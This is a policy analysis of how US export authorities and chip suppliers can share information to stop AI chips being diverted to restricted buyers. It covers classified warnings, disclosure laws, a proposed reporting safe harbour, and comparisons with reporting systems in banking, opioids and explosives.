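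Open sources have gaps, however. Trade data miss new front companies, and smugglers falsify the records by describing servers as adapters. The court cases on chip smuggling rest on text messages, photographs and export filings, but they are weak evidence that intelligence is unnecessary, because prosecutors avoid cases that would require them to reveal secrets in court. Intelligence probably matters most for detecting new, careful buyers whose papers are in order.

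Releasing the original report on the intercepted call would do much more damage to intelligence collection than releasing the name alone. A refusal can still alert the buyer. If the server maker drops the order the day after the director's call, the director may wonder whether the phone is tapped. Suppliers refuse orders for many reasons, though, and the more often BIS sends warnings, the less any single refusal reveals. BIS could also put a name from an intercept in a list with hundreds from trade data, so that nobody outside could tell which was which.

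The government can also use classified intelligence without releasing it. When a sale needs a licence, as the Malaysian company's order now does, BIS can check the parties against that intelligence and refuse the application. Classification therefore matters most when a sale needs no licence, and when an operator needs to know which of its existing tenants are front companies.

**A firm given only a name may miss the buyer's next attempt.** The firm can refuse an order because of the name, and it must comply if BIS imposes a licence requirement by letter, whether or not it knows why. But suppose BIS names the Malaysian company, the server maker turns it away, and a month later the director's cousin places the same order through a new company. With only the first company's name, the server maker sees an unknown customer. It might recognise the scheme if it also had the director's name, the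 address of the leased hall, the freight forwarder and the bank account used for the first deposit.

BIS should put identifying details in its warnings even when it has to leave out the evidence. These details identify a diversion network without revealing how anyone discovered it, and some are in public registers or the supplier's own files. BIS should withhold any detail that only the secret source could have supplied, such as an unregistered phone number.

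Giving firms reasons also matters when the customer is valuable. According to the Arabic summary, US officials told Nvidia of their concerns about Megaspeed after the 2024 visit, though it doesn't specify how soon. It also says they told the Singaporean authorities, but Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry says it didn't know of US interest until June 2025. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget, yet Nvidia didn't block the company until June 2025 at the earliest. Nvidia may have needed better reasons, or may not have wanted to lose the business. In either case, a vague expression of concern was too weak, and a licence requirement would have worked without any explanation.

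The argument therefore fails as a general rule. It is strongest when officials know about a buyer only from a source that could easily be compromised, sales to the buyer's country need no licence, and the supplier would not act on a name alone. Megaspeed doesn't fit that description. The secret memo added a reason for urgency, but officials also had their own inspection and commercial import records, so BIS could have restricted sales without mentioning espionage.

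### The company named in a warning

An unexplained warning also affects the company it names. Suppose the intelligence agency has confused the Malaysian director with another man of the same name. The server maker refuses the order, and so do two rivals that received the same letter. The company doesn't know why three suppliers turned it down, so it can't correct the mistake. The server maker can't correct it either, because it has only a name. If BIS had included the director's date of birth, the server maker might have cleared the company by checking his passport.

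Officials can also mislead suppliers by leaving out uncertainty when they shorten a report. Intelligence officials disagree about whether Alice Huang's contact with the ministry made her a spy. A one-line unclassified version, such as "the executive has ties to Chinese intelligence", would be accurate but hide the dispute, and a supplier would probably read it as an accusation. Analysts already grade their confidence in their judgements, and adding "low", "moderate" or "high" to an unclassified warning would usually reveal nothing about the source.

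US courts have given some protection to companies when officials act against them on secret evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farm projects, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. But Ralls was losing property it owned in the United States, whereas the Malaysian company would lose only a potential sale. A foreign firm with no US property would probably not have the same constitutional right.

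BIS could reduce the harm without revealing more secrets. Before each letter goes out, a cleared official from outside the case team could read the underlying report and check that the unclassified text doesn't overstate it. Each warning could expire after a year unless BIS renewed it, so that errors would not follow a company indefinitely. BIS could also invite companies that suspect they are the subject of a warning to submit their ownership records, leases and customer contracts, and review them without confirming that any letter exists. A smuggler could submit forged papers, but BIS could then compare them with the intelligence.

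## Legal limits on disclosing customer and case information

Most of what BIS and suppliers know about suspect buyers is unclassified, but other laws still restrict who may share it. Some prohibit disclosure, others require a formal step first, such as a subpoena, and the rest allow disclosure but leave enough risk of a lawsuit that a cautious lawyer may advise against it.

| Direction | Law | What it protects | Effect on sharing |
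|---|---|---|---|
| Government to firm | Export Control Reform Act | Licence files, firms' reports and case evidence | Bars publication, barely affects private warnings |
| Government to firm | Trade Secrets Act | Firms' business information in official hands | Slows |
| Government to firm | Census Bureau rules | Export filings | Slows |
| Government to firm | Bank Secrecy Act | Banks' reports of suspicious payments | Bars revealing the report |
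| Government to firm | Grand jury rule | Evidence put before a grand jury | Bars, with narrow exceptions |
| Firm to government | Stored Communications Act | Cloud customers' records and data | Bars most unprompted reports |
| Firm to government | Confidentiality clauses | Whatever the parties agreed | Deters |
| Firm to government | Foreign data and secrecy laws | Personal data, and all data stored in China | Varies by country |
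| Firm to firm | Antitrust law | Competition between suppliers | Deters |
| Firm to firm | Defamation, contract and discrimination law | The buyer | Deters |

### What BIS may tell a supplier

Under section 4820(h) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, BIS must keep information it obtains through licence applications, required reports and investigations from "public disclosure" unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest. A private letter to one server maker is not obviously public disclosure, and the subsection has no rule on sharing the information with firms. BIS has acted as though it may do so, since it sent companies its private supplier lists in 2024.

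The subsection is clearer about federal agencies. Those that enforce export controls must exchange relevant information as far as protecting their sources allows, and others can receive it case by case. The subsection sets no terms for answering a foreign government, such as Singapore's in the Megaspeed case. By contrast, Section 4588, part of a newer law on US investment in sensitive foreign technology, lets officials share information with allied and partner governments when national security requires it, according to CustomsMobile.

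BIS must also give its information, including what firms report to it, to a congressional committee if the chair or the senior minority member asks. In July 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026) announced that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was using a statutory power, presumably this one, to demand information on AI chip enforcement. A committee may publish what firms submitted in confidence only if the full committee decides that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest.

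Under the U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act*, an official who discloses a firm's business information "to any extent not authorized by law" faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and loses their job. The Act covers a firm's operations, its sources of income and even its "identity". If the server maker in the invented case reported the Malaysian order, BIS could not forward that report to a rival without legal authorization.

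In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can make a disclosure "authorized by law" if it has the force of law and rests on a power that Congress granted. BIS's regulations provide for is-informed letters, so those have a firm basis. BIS describes red-flag letters and supplier lists only in guidance, and would have to defend them under its general powers, such as the power to issue orders and guidelines. An official who is unsure will ask a lawyer before warning anyone. Because only saying too much carries a risk of prosecution, the official also has a reason to stay silent.

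BIS can avoid most of this difficulty by sending only its own conclusion. "This company may divert servers" contains nothing from the first supplier's files except the buyer's name. If BIS needs to send more, it should get a written promise of confidentiality, because the Trade Secrets Act doesn't bind a private company that receives a warning. In an opinion reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site, the Justice Department considered a regulator that wanted to share companies' information with other agencies. It noted that those agencies, by contrast, would have to keep the information confidential and would be subject to the Act themselves.

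Section 301(g) of title 13 exempts export filings from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary decides that the exemption is contrary to the national interest. Census Bureau regulations, in the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, limit the use of filings to official purposes that the Secretary authorises. They also forbid exporters to release a filing for "nonofficial" purposes, which include giving it to a private firm or a foreign government, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. An American exporter therefore can't give its filing to Singapore's police, although this rule doesn't stop it from giving them the invoice.

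Ship manifests are more open, and trade-data companies sell information from them. However, a shipper can ask customs to keep its name and address confidential, and US law does not make aircraft manifests public in the same way. Servers often travel by air, so ship manifests, the most convenient public source, omit many server shipments.

### Bank reports and grand juries

In the invented case, the bank's report of payments from Shenzhen would be among the hardest evidence to share. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, neither the bank nor an official may tell anyone involved in the transaction that the bank reported it. Treasury regulations extend the secrecy to any information that would reveal that a report exists. Officials may disclose a report when their duties require it, but Treasury doesn't count giving one to a private party on request as such a duty. A server maker that received the payments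 is involved in the transaction, so the Act's ban on telling those involved applies to it.

The secrecy covers the report but not the payments it describes. BIS could use the report as a lead, obtain the account records by subpoena and base its warning on them. It could also tell the server maker to ask for proof of where the deposit came from, a request that many kinds of evidence could prompt. Using a subpoena takes weeks, and asking for proof depends on the buyer's answer.

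Grand jury secrecy can stop BIS from using evidence even for its own purposes. A federal grand jury is a group of citizens that hears evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure bars prosecutors and the agents helping them from revealing what happens before the grand jury, and a court can punish a knowing breach as contempt. BIS agents helping prosecutors may normally use the evidence only to enforce criminal law, so they can't use a document they saw only through the grand jury to justify warning a supplier.

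One exception to grand jury secrecy lets prosecutors pass foreign intelligence information to national security officials, and a judge can allow some other disclosures. The secrecy rule also doesn't cover facts that BIS learned independently, and it doesn't bind witnesses, so a supplier that testified can usually repeat what it knows. BIS can protect its ability to warn suppliers by recording what it knew before prosecutors took over a case. BIS had inspected Megaspeed itself, so grand jury secrecy would not have justified leaving other suppliers uninformed.

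### What a supplier may tell BIS

No general US statute stops a server maker from reporting a suspicious order to BIS, but a confidentiality clause in the sales contract might. Such clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception lets the seller answer a compulsory records demand, but it doesn't cover a voluntary report. US courts are reluctant to enforce a promise to hide a crime, but that may not protect a seller whose suspicion turns out to be wrong.

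Congress has given employees more protection than their employers when they report suspected violations to the government. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual who gives a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade secret law. A company has no equivalent immunity if its report breaches a contract. It could avoid such a breach by adding a sentence to its standard terms that allows it to report unresolved red flags to export authorities.

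Cloud providers face a much stricter rule, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers any company that offers the public a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines as computer storage or processing provided through an electronic communications system. Renting out AI chips over the internet appears to fit this definition. The Act probably doesn't cover a landlord that provides only space and power for a tenant's own servers, and it might not cover a data centre built for one customer.

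Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids these providers from knowingly giving a governmental entity a record or other information about a customer, including the customer's name, payments and usage, even if the provider thinks they show a crime. Disclosure is lawful if the customer consents, if it is necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's "rights or property", or if the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The danger exception does not cover a suspicion that a customer is training a model for a company in Beijing.

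The Act has stricter rules for the contents of a customer's files, which a provider generally may not give to anyone. But a provider may give contents to a law enforcement agency if it found them by accident and they appear to concern a crime. The section has no such exception for records. On a literal reading, an engineer who accidentally finds a file naming the Beijing client during a repair could give BIS agents the file but not the tenant's invoice.

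A "governmental entity" means a US federal, state or local body. The Act therefore lets a provider give customer records to private companies, including its competitors, and doesn't appear to stop it from giving them to Malaysia's trade ministry. This leaves providers less free to report voluntarily on controlled American chips to the US government, which imposes the controls, than to private companies or foreign governments.

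BIS can get the same records by making a formal request. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets stricter requirements for more revealing information.

| What BIS wants | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Records kept from deletion for 90 days, renewable once | A request |
| Name, address, type and length of service, session times, network address and source of payment | An administrative subpoena |
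| Other records, such as logs showing that all the chips worked as one cluster | A court order based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation, or a warrant |
| The tenant's code and data | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the tenant |

The export statute lets BIS subpoena a tenant's records without telling the tenant, and nobody can sue the provider for complying. The Act thus only slows an investigation that has already begun, but it can prevent one from beginning if only the provider has suspicions. A server maker may answer a Project Guardian request, but under the Act a cloud provider generally can't give BIS a tenant's records in response without the tenant's consent or a subpoena.

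A customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Civil action* (2019) provides for actual damages plus any profits the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000 in total, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful. An honest customer would be more likely to sue than a front company, which would probably not want to explain its business in court. Large providers may worry more about losing the trust of other customers than about the damages from one lawsuit.

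The Act mentions foreign providers in its rules on compulsory requests but not in its ban on voluntary disclosure, which is unlikely to bind a Malaysian operator with no American business. American providers are therefore the most restricted in what they can voluntarily disclose to American officials.

### Data and secrecy laws abroad

| Place | What the law restricts | What it leaves open | Effect |
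|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Personal data, including transfers abroad, under the General Data Protection Regulation. A foreign agency's order does not justify a transfer by itself | Company data, and transfers on limited grounds such as pursuing or defending legal claims | Slows |
| Singapore | Personal data, under the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Company data, business contact details, and some disclosures for investigations | Mainly deters |
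| Malaysia | Personal data from commercial transactions, under the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 | Company data, and disclosures needed to prevent or detect a crime | Mainly deters |
| China | Giving foreign law enforcement any data stored in China without official approval, under the Data Security Law of 2021 | Data stored elsewhere, though another law forbids helping to carry out foreign sanctions that China considers discriminatory | Bars |

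The first three laws protect people, not companies, so a Malaysian distributor can usually report that a company ordered 64 servers and declined installation. A useful warning also needs the director's name, personal phone number and passport, which are harder to share. Firms in the EU can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so their lawyers are likely to want a legal basis for sharing each name.

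Reporting to local officials first may be easier. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or to move them through the country. A Malaysian distributor that suspects an unlicensed shipment to China can therefore report a possible breach of local law to its own government. BIS would then depend on Malaysia to pass the report on.

Chinese law is a barrier to disclosure. A supplier's Shanghai office may hold the messages in which a salesperson learned who the real buyer was, but sending them to BIS without Beijing's approval would be illegal. Suppliers could keep records of sales made in other countries on servers outside China. Even then, a Chinese company that lost an order could sue the supplier in China for helping to carry out discriminatory measures.

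### Rival suppliers and refused buyers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Dell and Super Micro exchanged the names of suspect customers, a court might worry that the lists could help them divide up the market. It might also worry that an agreement to refuse the same buyers could be an illegal boycott. Successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the worst cases.

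Sharing information to prevent fraud is much easier to defend. *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) involved contractors who obtained several contracts for cement for the same building and kept the surplus when prices rose. The manufacturers exchanged details of the contracts so that they could refuse deliveries they did not owe, and the Supreme Court found no violation. Suppliers would be doing something quite similar if they compared the orders of a buyer that had given each of them false papers.

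The manufacturers in that case still made their own decisions, and chip suppliers should also decide separately whether to sell. They could share the buyer's name and the red flag but leave out prices and sales plans. They could also ask the Justice Department's antitrust division for a letter stating whether it would object, or send their reports to BIS and let BIS warn other suppliers. With those precautions, antitrust law mainly discourages suppliers from sharing information rather than prohibiting it.

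The buyer may also have a claim against the seller. An American seller is generally free to choose its customers, so a buyer turned away before a contract is signed has little basis to sue. After signing, the outcome depends on whether the contract allows cancellation for export-control reasons. An is-informed letter gives the seller a strong defence, because shipping without a licence would be illegal. A red-flag letter gives a weaker defence, because the seller may still ship if it resolves the concern.

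A company takes a greater legal risk by repeating a suspicion about a buyer than by acting on it. If it wrongly calls a buyer a smuggler, it may face a defamation claim. US courts usually protect good-faith statements to officials or to people with a shared interest, but the speaker can lose that protection if they knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Federal law also forbids refusing a contract because of race, which courts interpret to include ancestry. A seller may ask where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters, but refusing a buyer because its director has a Chinese surname could be illegal.

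### May a cloud provider report a tenant unasked?

Suppose the Singapore reseller with the hidden Beijing client rents its 1,024 H100s from an American provider. The provider notices that the chips have worked as one cluster for five weeks and that the reseller's staff log in from China. BIS has not contacted the provider.

The provider generally may not tell BIS who the tenant is or what its records show. Its best lawful option would be consent, if the reseller had accepted terms allowing reports to export authorities. Without consent, the provider could argue that a report protects its "rights or property", because the tenant's lies might expose the provider to penalties or prevent it from getting chips in the future. This argument is plausible but risky to rely on. Even asking BIS to send a subpoena about an unnamed tenant might disclose customer information if BIS could work out who the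 tenant was.

The provider may question the tenant or end the contract, but BIS learns nothing if the provider only ends the contract. The provider may also tell its server supplier, which has to ask about tenants anyway. The Act would not stop the supplier from telling BIS, though a court might object if the provider used the supplier only to pass information to the government.

Suppose BIS hears about the reseller from another source and subpoenas the provider. BIS is then probably allowed to warn a rival provider, as long as the warning is private and contains only the reseller's name and BIS's own conclusion. A Project Guardian request fits best, because the rival may never have dealt with the reseller. To be useful, the request should come with a subpoena for the reseller's account records, because without one the rival may be unable to tell BIS whether the reseller is already a customer.

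The Stored Communications Act does not bar the two providers from comparing their records about the reseller directly. Doing so could reveal a client who has split 1,024 chips between them to keep each share below the 12 million TPP limit. The providers would still have to consider antitrust law, their contracts and the risk of defaming an honest reseller.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

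Congress has already removed similar obstacles for computer security through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share certain information with the government and each other despite other laws that would forbid it. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the Act also limits liability, exempts shared information from public-records requests and guarantees that sharing does not waive legal privileges. *Senate continuing resolution includes CISA 2015 reauthorization, reversing reductions in force* (Friedman, 2025) notes that the Act protects companies from antitrust claims as well. Such legal protection for sharing in a prescribed way is called a safe harbour.

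As of 5 December 2026, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire on 11 December. It had already expired on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November and lapsed again for several days early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress has since extended it twice. A provision in the House's defence bill would keep it in force until 2035, and 35 business associations support it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senate leaders are still negotiating a package that might combine government funding with the defence bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process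 For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

Renewing the Act would do almost nothing to help suppliers share information about chip orders. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of malicious software or a weakness in a computer system, and of measures to defend against them. A false end-user certificate is not such an indicator, because it deceives a salesperson rather than attacking a computer. The Act also states that it does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists. The government may use the information it receives only for listed purposes, which include fighting espionage and some kinds of fraud but not enforcing export controls.

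The protection could apply in a few cases. If hackers stole a company's cloud account and used its chips for a restricted tenant, the provider could share technical evidence of the break-in. A method of disabling a chip's location check might also count as a way of defeating a security control. In both cases, the protection would cover the technique more clearly than the buyer's name.

The lapses provide some evidence about how much a safe harbour matters. Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) says that sharing continued during the first lapse, though companies had to reassess their legal risks. So losing the protection did not stop sharing where the underlying law allowed it. However, the gap lasted only six weeks, and those companies already had working arrangements, which a chip supplier deciding whether to make its first report lacks.

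### What a safe harbour for diversion reports would need

A server maker has less need of a new law than a cloud provider does, because a contract clause can remove most of its difficulty with disclosure. A cloud provider could also ask tenants for consent, and BIS could make that a condition of licences to supply data centres. Front companies would presumably sign, since they already agree to other terms. But existing contracts would need changing, and tenants could move to a provider that didn't ask for consent, whereas a statute would cover every provider at once.

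| Provision | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Cover reports to BIS about orders for controlled AI chips and large rentals of them, where a red flag remains unresolved | Stop the law from becoming a general permission to report customers |
| Override the Stored Communications Act and confidentiality clauses for the customer's name and the red flag only | Let the provider start an inquiry while BIS still needs a subpoena for the rest |
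| Protect good-faith reports that the firm supports with a written reason | Cover honest mistakes but not malicious reports |
| Allow suppliers to exchange names and red flags, but not prices or sales plans | Reduce antitrust risk |
| Bar BIS from using a report made before shipment as proof of knowledge, provided the firm holds the order until BIS replies | Remove the penalty for asking |
| Require BIS to reply within ten working days | Prevent an honest buyer from waiting indefinitely |
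| Leave the firm liable for earlier sales | Prevent a supplier from buying an amnesty by informing on its customer |

The fifth provision matters most to a server maker that is hesitant to contact BIS, because a call about a doubtful order can currently help to show that the seller knew of a high probability of diversion. Individuals whom BIS compels to testify can't refuse by citing the right against self-incrimination, but if they claim it, prosecutors can't use their answers against them in most criminal cases. Individuals who volunteer the same facts don't have this statutory protection.

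Privacy advocates could object that a safe harbour would let officials get information by asking for it, when the 1986 Act requires legal process. Providers depend on BIS for licences, so they might feel unable to refuse a request for reports on all tenants with Chinese links. Limiting the first report to a name and a red flag answers much of this objection. The law should also forbid BIS to request reports on whole groups of tenants, and require it to publish how many reports it receives and how many lead to a subpoena.

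A harder objection is that a safe harbour would prevent innocent buyers from suing suppliers that made an honest mistake in reporting them. Today a company that loses business because of a false accusation can at least try to sue the accuser. Buyers would often not know that a report existed, and they could not easily sue BIS over a private warning either.

BIS would therefore need to check a report before warning other suppliers, and delete the report after a set period if it found nothing. When BIS clears a buyer, it should tell the suppliers it warned. The law should still allow lawsuits over knowingly false reports and over refusals to sell based on ancestry. Even with these rules, some honest companies would lose orders without compensation. Congress could create a small fund to compensate buyers that BIS later cleared, but paying them would reveal that there had been a warning, so BIS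 would have to wait until disclosure could no longer harm an investigation.

Congress could address part of this through the Chip Security Act, which has cleared the last committee hurdle to joining the final defence bill, with few changes, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Cotton's version requires licence holders to report credible signs of diversion. If the final text keeps that duty, they could cite it when a customer complains that a disclosure broke a confidentiality clause.

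## Results of similar reporting systems in banking, medicines, explosives and defence

A duty to report signs of diversion would be new to chip suppliers, but other industries have had similar duties for years. American banks must report suspicious transactions, drug distributors must report suspicious orders for opioids, and defence contractors must report strangers who seek secret technology. In the European Union, sellers of chemicals that can be used to make bombs must report suspicious buyers. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of wrongdoing that any of these systems catches. Agencies usually publish how many reports they received, but auditors have found that the agencies often did not record what happened after a report.

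| System | Who reports | Trigger | Legal protection | What the reporter hears back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reports | Banks, money transmitters, casinos and others | A completed or attempted transaction that may involve crime, generally from $5,000 for banks | Immunity from lawsuits over the report | General alerts, but little about individual reports |
| UK money-laundering taskforce | More than 200 member organisations | A police inquiry or a member's own findings | A law that lifts duties of confidence when firms inform the National Crime Agency | Direct discussion, and alerts to the industry |
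| US opioid orders | Drug manufacturers and distributors | An order of unusual size, pattern or frequency | None in the section that creates the duty | Figures on a customer's purchases from other distributors |
| EU explosives precursors | Sellers and online marketplaces | A purchase or attempted purchase that may be for illegal explosives | The right to refuse the sale | Depends on the national police |
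| US defence contacts | Contractors cleared to hold classified material | An attempt to get secrets or exploit an employee | Reporting is a condition of the clearance | Threat briefings |
| Nuclear supply | Firms that volunteer, through their governments | A suspicious inquiry about nuclear-related goods | Confidential handling | Little |

### Bank reports that mostly help existing cases

American banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's FinCEN, usually within 30 days of noticing them. Firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

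The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, publish the clearest figures on how they use the reports. In nearly nine in ten of the cases they opened that year, the main suspect appeared in at least one bank filing, but only 11.7% of their cases began with a filing. Most of those began with a suspicious activity report, so such reports started roughly one investigation in ten. In cases that did not begin with a filing, any bank records helped with a suspect whom the investigators already had.

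That year, the FBI arrested 5,957 people tied to bank filings. FinCEN also lists about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, 0.4% of the year's total, on people the FBI was investigating under five of its programmes. Because 464 agencies can search the reports and an old one can become useful years later, the share eventually used must be higher, but nobody can say by how much. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect cases, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback. In a FinCEN survey of users, 90% of respondents said the data had helped them find new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

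A bank that rarely hears which reports helped has reason to file when in doubt, because regulators punish missing reports more readily than useless ones. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three firms, including TD Bank. The problem is larger for routine reports. Firms filed about 167 million reports of large cash transactions between fiscal 2014 and 2023, and GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) concluded that changes could reduce the burden and still leave law enforcement with useful information.

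FinCEN's best outcome figures come from a much smaller channel, the Rapid Response Program, through which it asks foreign counterparts to stop money that fraudsters have stolen. It made 392 referrals in fiscal 2025, covering $362.6 million. Its partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million went back to victims. These reports are unusually good because the victim already knows a crime has happened and where the money went. They also reach someone who can freeze the money before it moves again.

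### One name, sent to every bank

The government also shares information with banks. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency with credible evidence against a suspect can have FinCEN send the suspect's name to financial institutions across the country. Each one searches its recent accounts and transactions, normally within two weeks, and reports whether it has a match. The agency then needs a subpoena or similar order to get the records.

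In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies to 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 positive replies, about nine per name. Some of these may be mistaken matches, and FinCEN does not say how many led to charges. Investigators used such requests in 14 of the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, but nominated cases are not a typical sample.

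The procedure would work well for detecting chip diversion. In the invented case, BIS could send the Malaysian director's name and company address to every large server maker and cloud provider and learn within two weeks which of them had dealt with him. Unlike Project Guardian requests, section 314(a) requests are compulsory and cover firms' past records. Congress would have to create a chip version, partly because of the Stored Communications Act's limits on American cloud providers.

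Section 314(b) protects registered financial institutions from being sued for sharing suspicions with one another. More than 7,200 had registered by fiscal 2025, up from more than 6,100 a year earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). But the number that mentioned such sharing in a suspicious activity report stayed at about 1,690, while the number of reports that mentioned it rose by 36% to 65,480, or 1.4% of all reports. These figures understate how much institutions share, because sharing can also clear a customer, leaving nothing to report. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from institutions that were already sharing. Legal protection alone may not persuade a chip supplier that has never shared information with a rival to start.

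### A small British taskforce

British firms filed about 867,000 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Some of these were requests for permission. For example, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the authorities before making it, and gains a legal defence if they agree or don't reply within seven working days. Tens of thousands of such requests helped the authorities restrain a record £383 million that year. A server maker that held a doubtful order until BIS replied would be doing much the same.

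Police officers and bank staff in the UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) discuss particular cases, and the banks search their own records for suspects and accounts. The taskforce began as a pilot in 2015 with 12 members and now has more than 200, including telecoms and technology firms. In ten years it supported more than 1,200 operations, identified over 10,000 criminal accounts and provided intelligence that led directly to the arrests of more than 419 people, according to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*.

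The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* credits JMLIT with 105 arrests, 326 new suspects and 1,638 new accounts in one year, along with £47.2 million identified, restrained, seized or filed for civil recovery. These figures cover results that JMLIT generated "directly or indirectly", while the arrest figure in the ten-year total counts only direct ones, so comparing the two could overstate any rise in JMLIT's productivity. Neither document estimates how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway.

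Since July 2025, the agency has also had a permanent joint team in which investigators and staff from five banks analyse combined account data. By the time of the annual report, the team had sent law enforcement more than 100 pieces of intelligence, and these led the agency to open more than 50 pieces of work of its own. That is a far higher rate of use than for ordinary bank reports, but the figures do not measure how many crimes were stopped.

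One of the agency's cases closely resembles chip diversion. Thai officials seized a box of British SIM cards at the border, apparently bound for scam centres in Southeast Asia. The agency matched the serial numbers with British suppliers, and telecoms operators then shared the numbers with technology and financial firms, which could look for fraudulent accounts that used them. An inspector who found Nvidia servers in Shenzhen could trace them in the same way if the manufacturer kept good sales records. However, the manufacturer usually cannot switch off a diverted server, while a telecoms operator can disconnect a SIM card.

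### Why opioid reports did not stop diversion

Opioids are perhaps the closest parallel to AI chips. Both are legal products that manufacturers sell through distributors, and both sometimes reach buyers who should not have them. Federal regulations have long required opioid manufacturers and distributors to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2018. Everyone who handles these drugs commercially must also register with the DEA, which calls the result a closed system of distribution.

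The reports were of little use for much of the opioid crisis, partly because the DEA did not keep them where its staff could find them. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report, but the central database contained reports from only eight, which had agreed with the DEA to report to headquarters. The others sent theirs to field offices. When the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General asked for those reports for its *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), the DEA could not locate them. DEA officials told auditors for GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) that field offices kept some reports in accordion folders.

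Drug distributors left many orders unreported. In a 2017 settlement, the Justice Department said that McKesson, one of the largest distributors, had filled more than 1.6 million orders from a Colorado warehouse over five years and reported 16 of them as suspicious. McKesson paid $150 million. A distributor earned money on every order it filled, and its customers would not welcome a report.

The DEA also received routine sales data, the equivalent of BIS's new monthly reports, covering about 72 million transactions a year. Because some firms filed only quarterly, the agency often had to wait a full year for complete data. GAO found that the DEA did little automated searching for unusual patterns, such as large quantities recorded as destroyed or purchases a company could not account for. The agency compared companies' reported sales with their customers' reported purchases mainly when a field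 office asked.

The DEA was also slow to act, so better information would not have been enough. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, from 2013 the DEA rarely used its strongest tool, an order that immediately suspends a company's registration. It also allowed manufacturers to produce more than four times as much oxycodone in 2013 as in 2002.

In October 2019, the DEA opened an online system that requires firms to say why each order is suspicious. Its use was voluntary, so firms could still report by email, fax or telephone, and those reports could remain in separate files. Firms also used their own methods to decide which orders were suspicious, and one company representative called these methods "wildly different". These differences made it hard to compare two distributors' reports on the same pharmacy.

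In return, the DEA has since 2018 let distributors look up how many other distributors supplied a pharmacy over the past six months and how much each sold, without identifying the sellers. When GAO examined the tool, a distributor with thousands of customers had to search for them one at a time, and only one employee could log in. But a similar tool for chips could show a server maker that a Malaysian buyer had already ordered 10 million TPP from others, enough to put a small further order over the limit if the buyer's main tenants were from Beijing. Congress required the DEA to share its data, and BIS would probably want the same legal backing.

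### False professionals and explosive chemicals

EU rules since 2014 have required sellers to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be made into explosives. In its 2018 proposal for stricter rules, the European Commission wrote that member states had received more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts, but that people were still making illegal explosives from the chemicals. According to its *Impact Assessment* (2018), attacks involving home-made explosives killed at least 195 people and injured over 1,000 between November 2015 and May 2017. These figures include the Paris attacks, in which gunmen killed most of the victims.

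An increase in reports could mean that sellers had become more alert or that more people were trying to buy the chemicals. The Commission declined to publish details of incidents because they could reveal weaknesses or jeopardise investigations, so outsiders cannot tell how many plots the reports exposed. At least one report helped police find a bomb. In 2015, staff at a hardware store near Frankfurt told police about a couple who had bought three litres of hydrogen peroxide, and police found a pipe bomb at the couple's home. The staff had a direct reason to be suspicious because the quantity was too large for ordinary household use.

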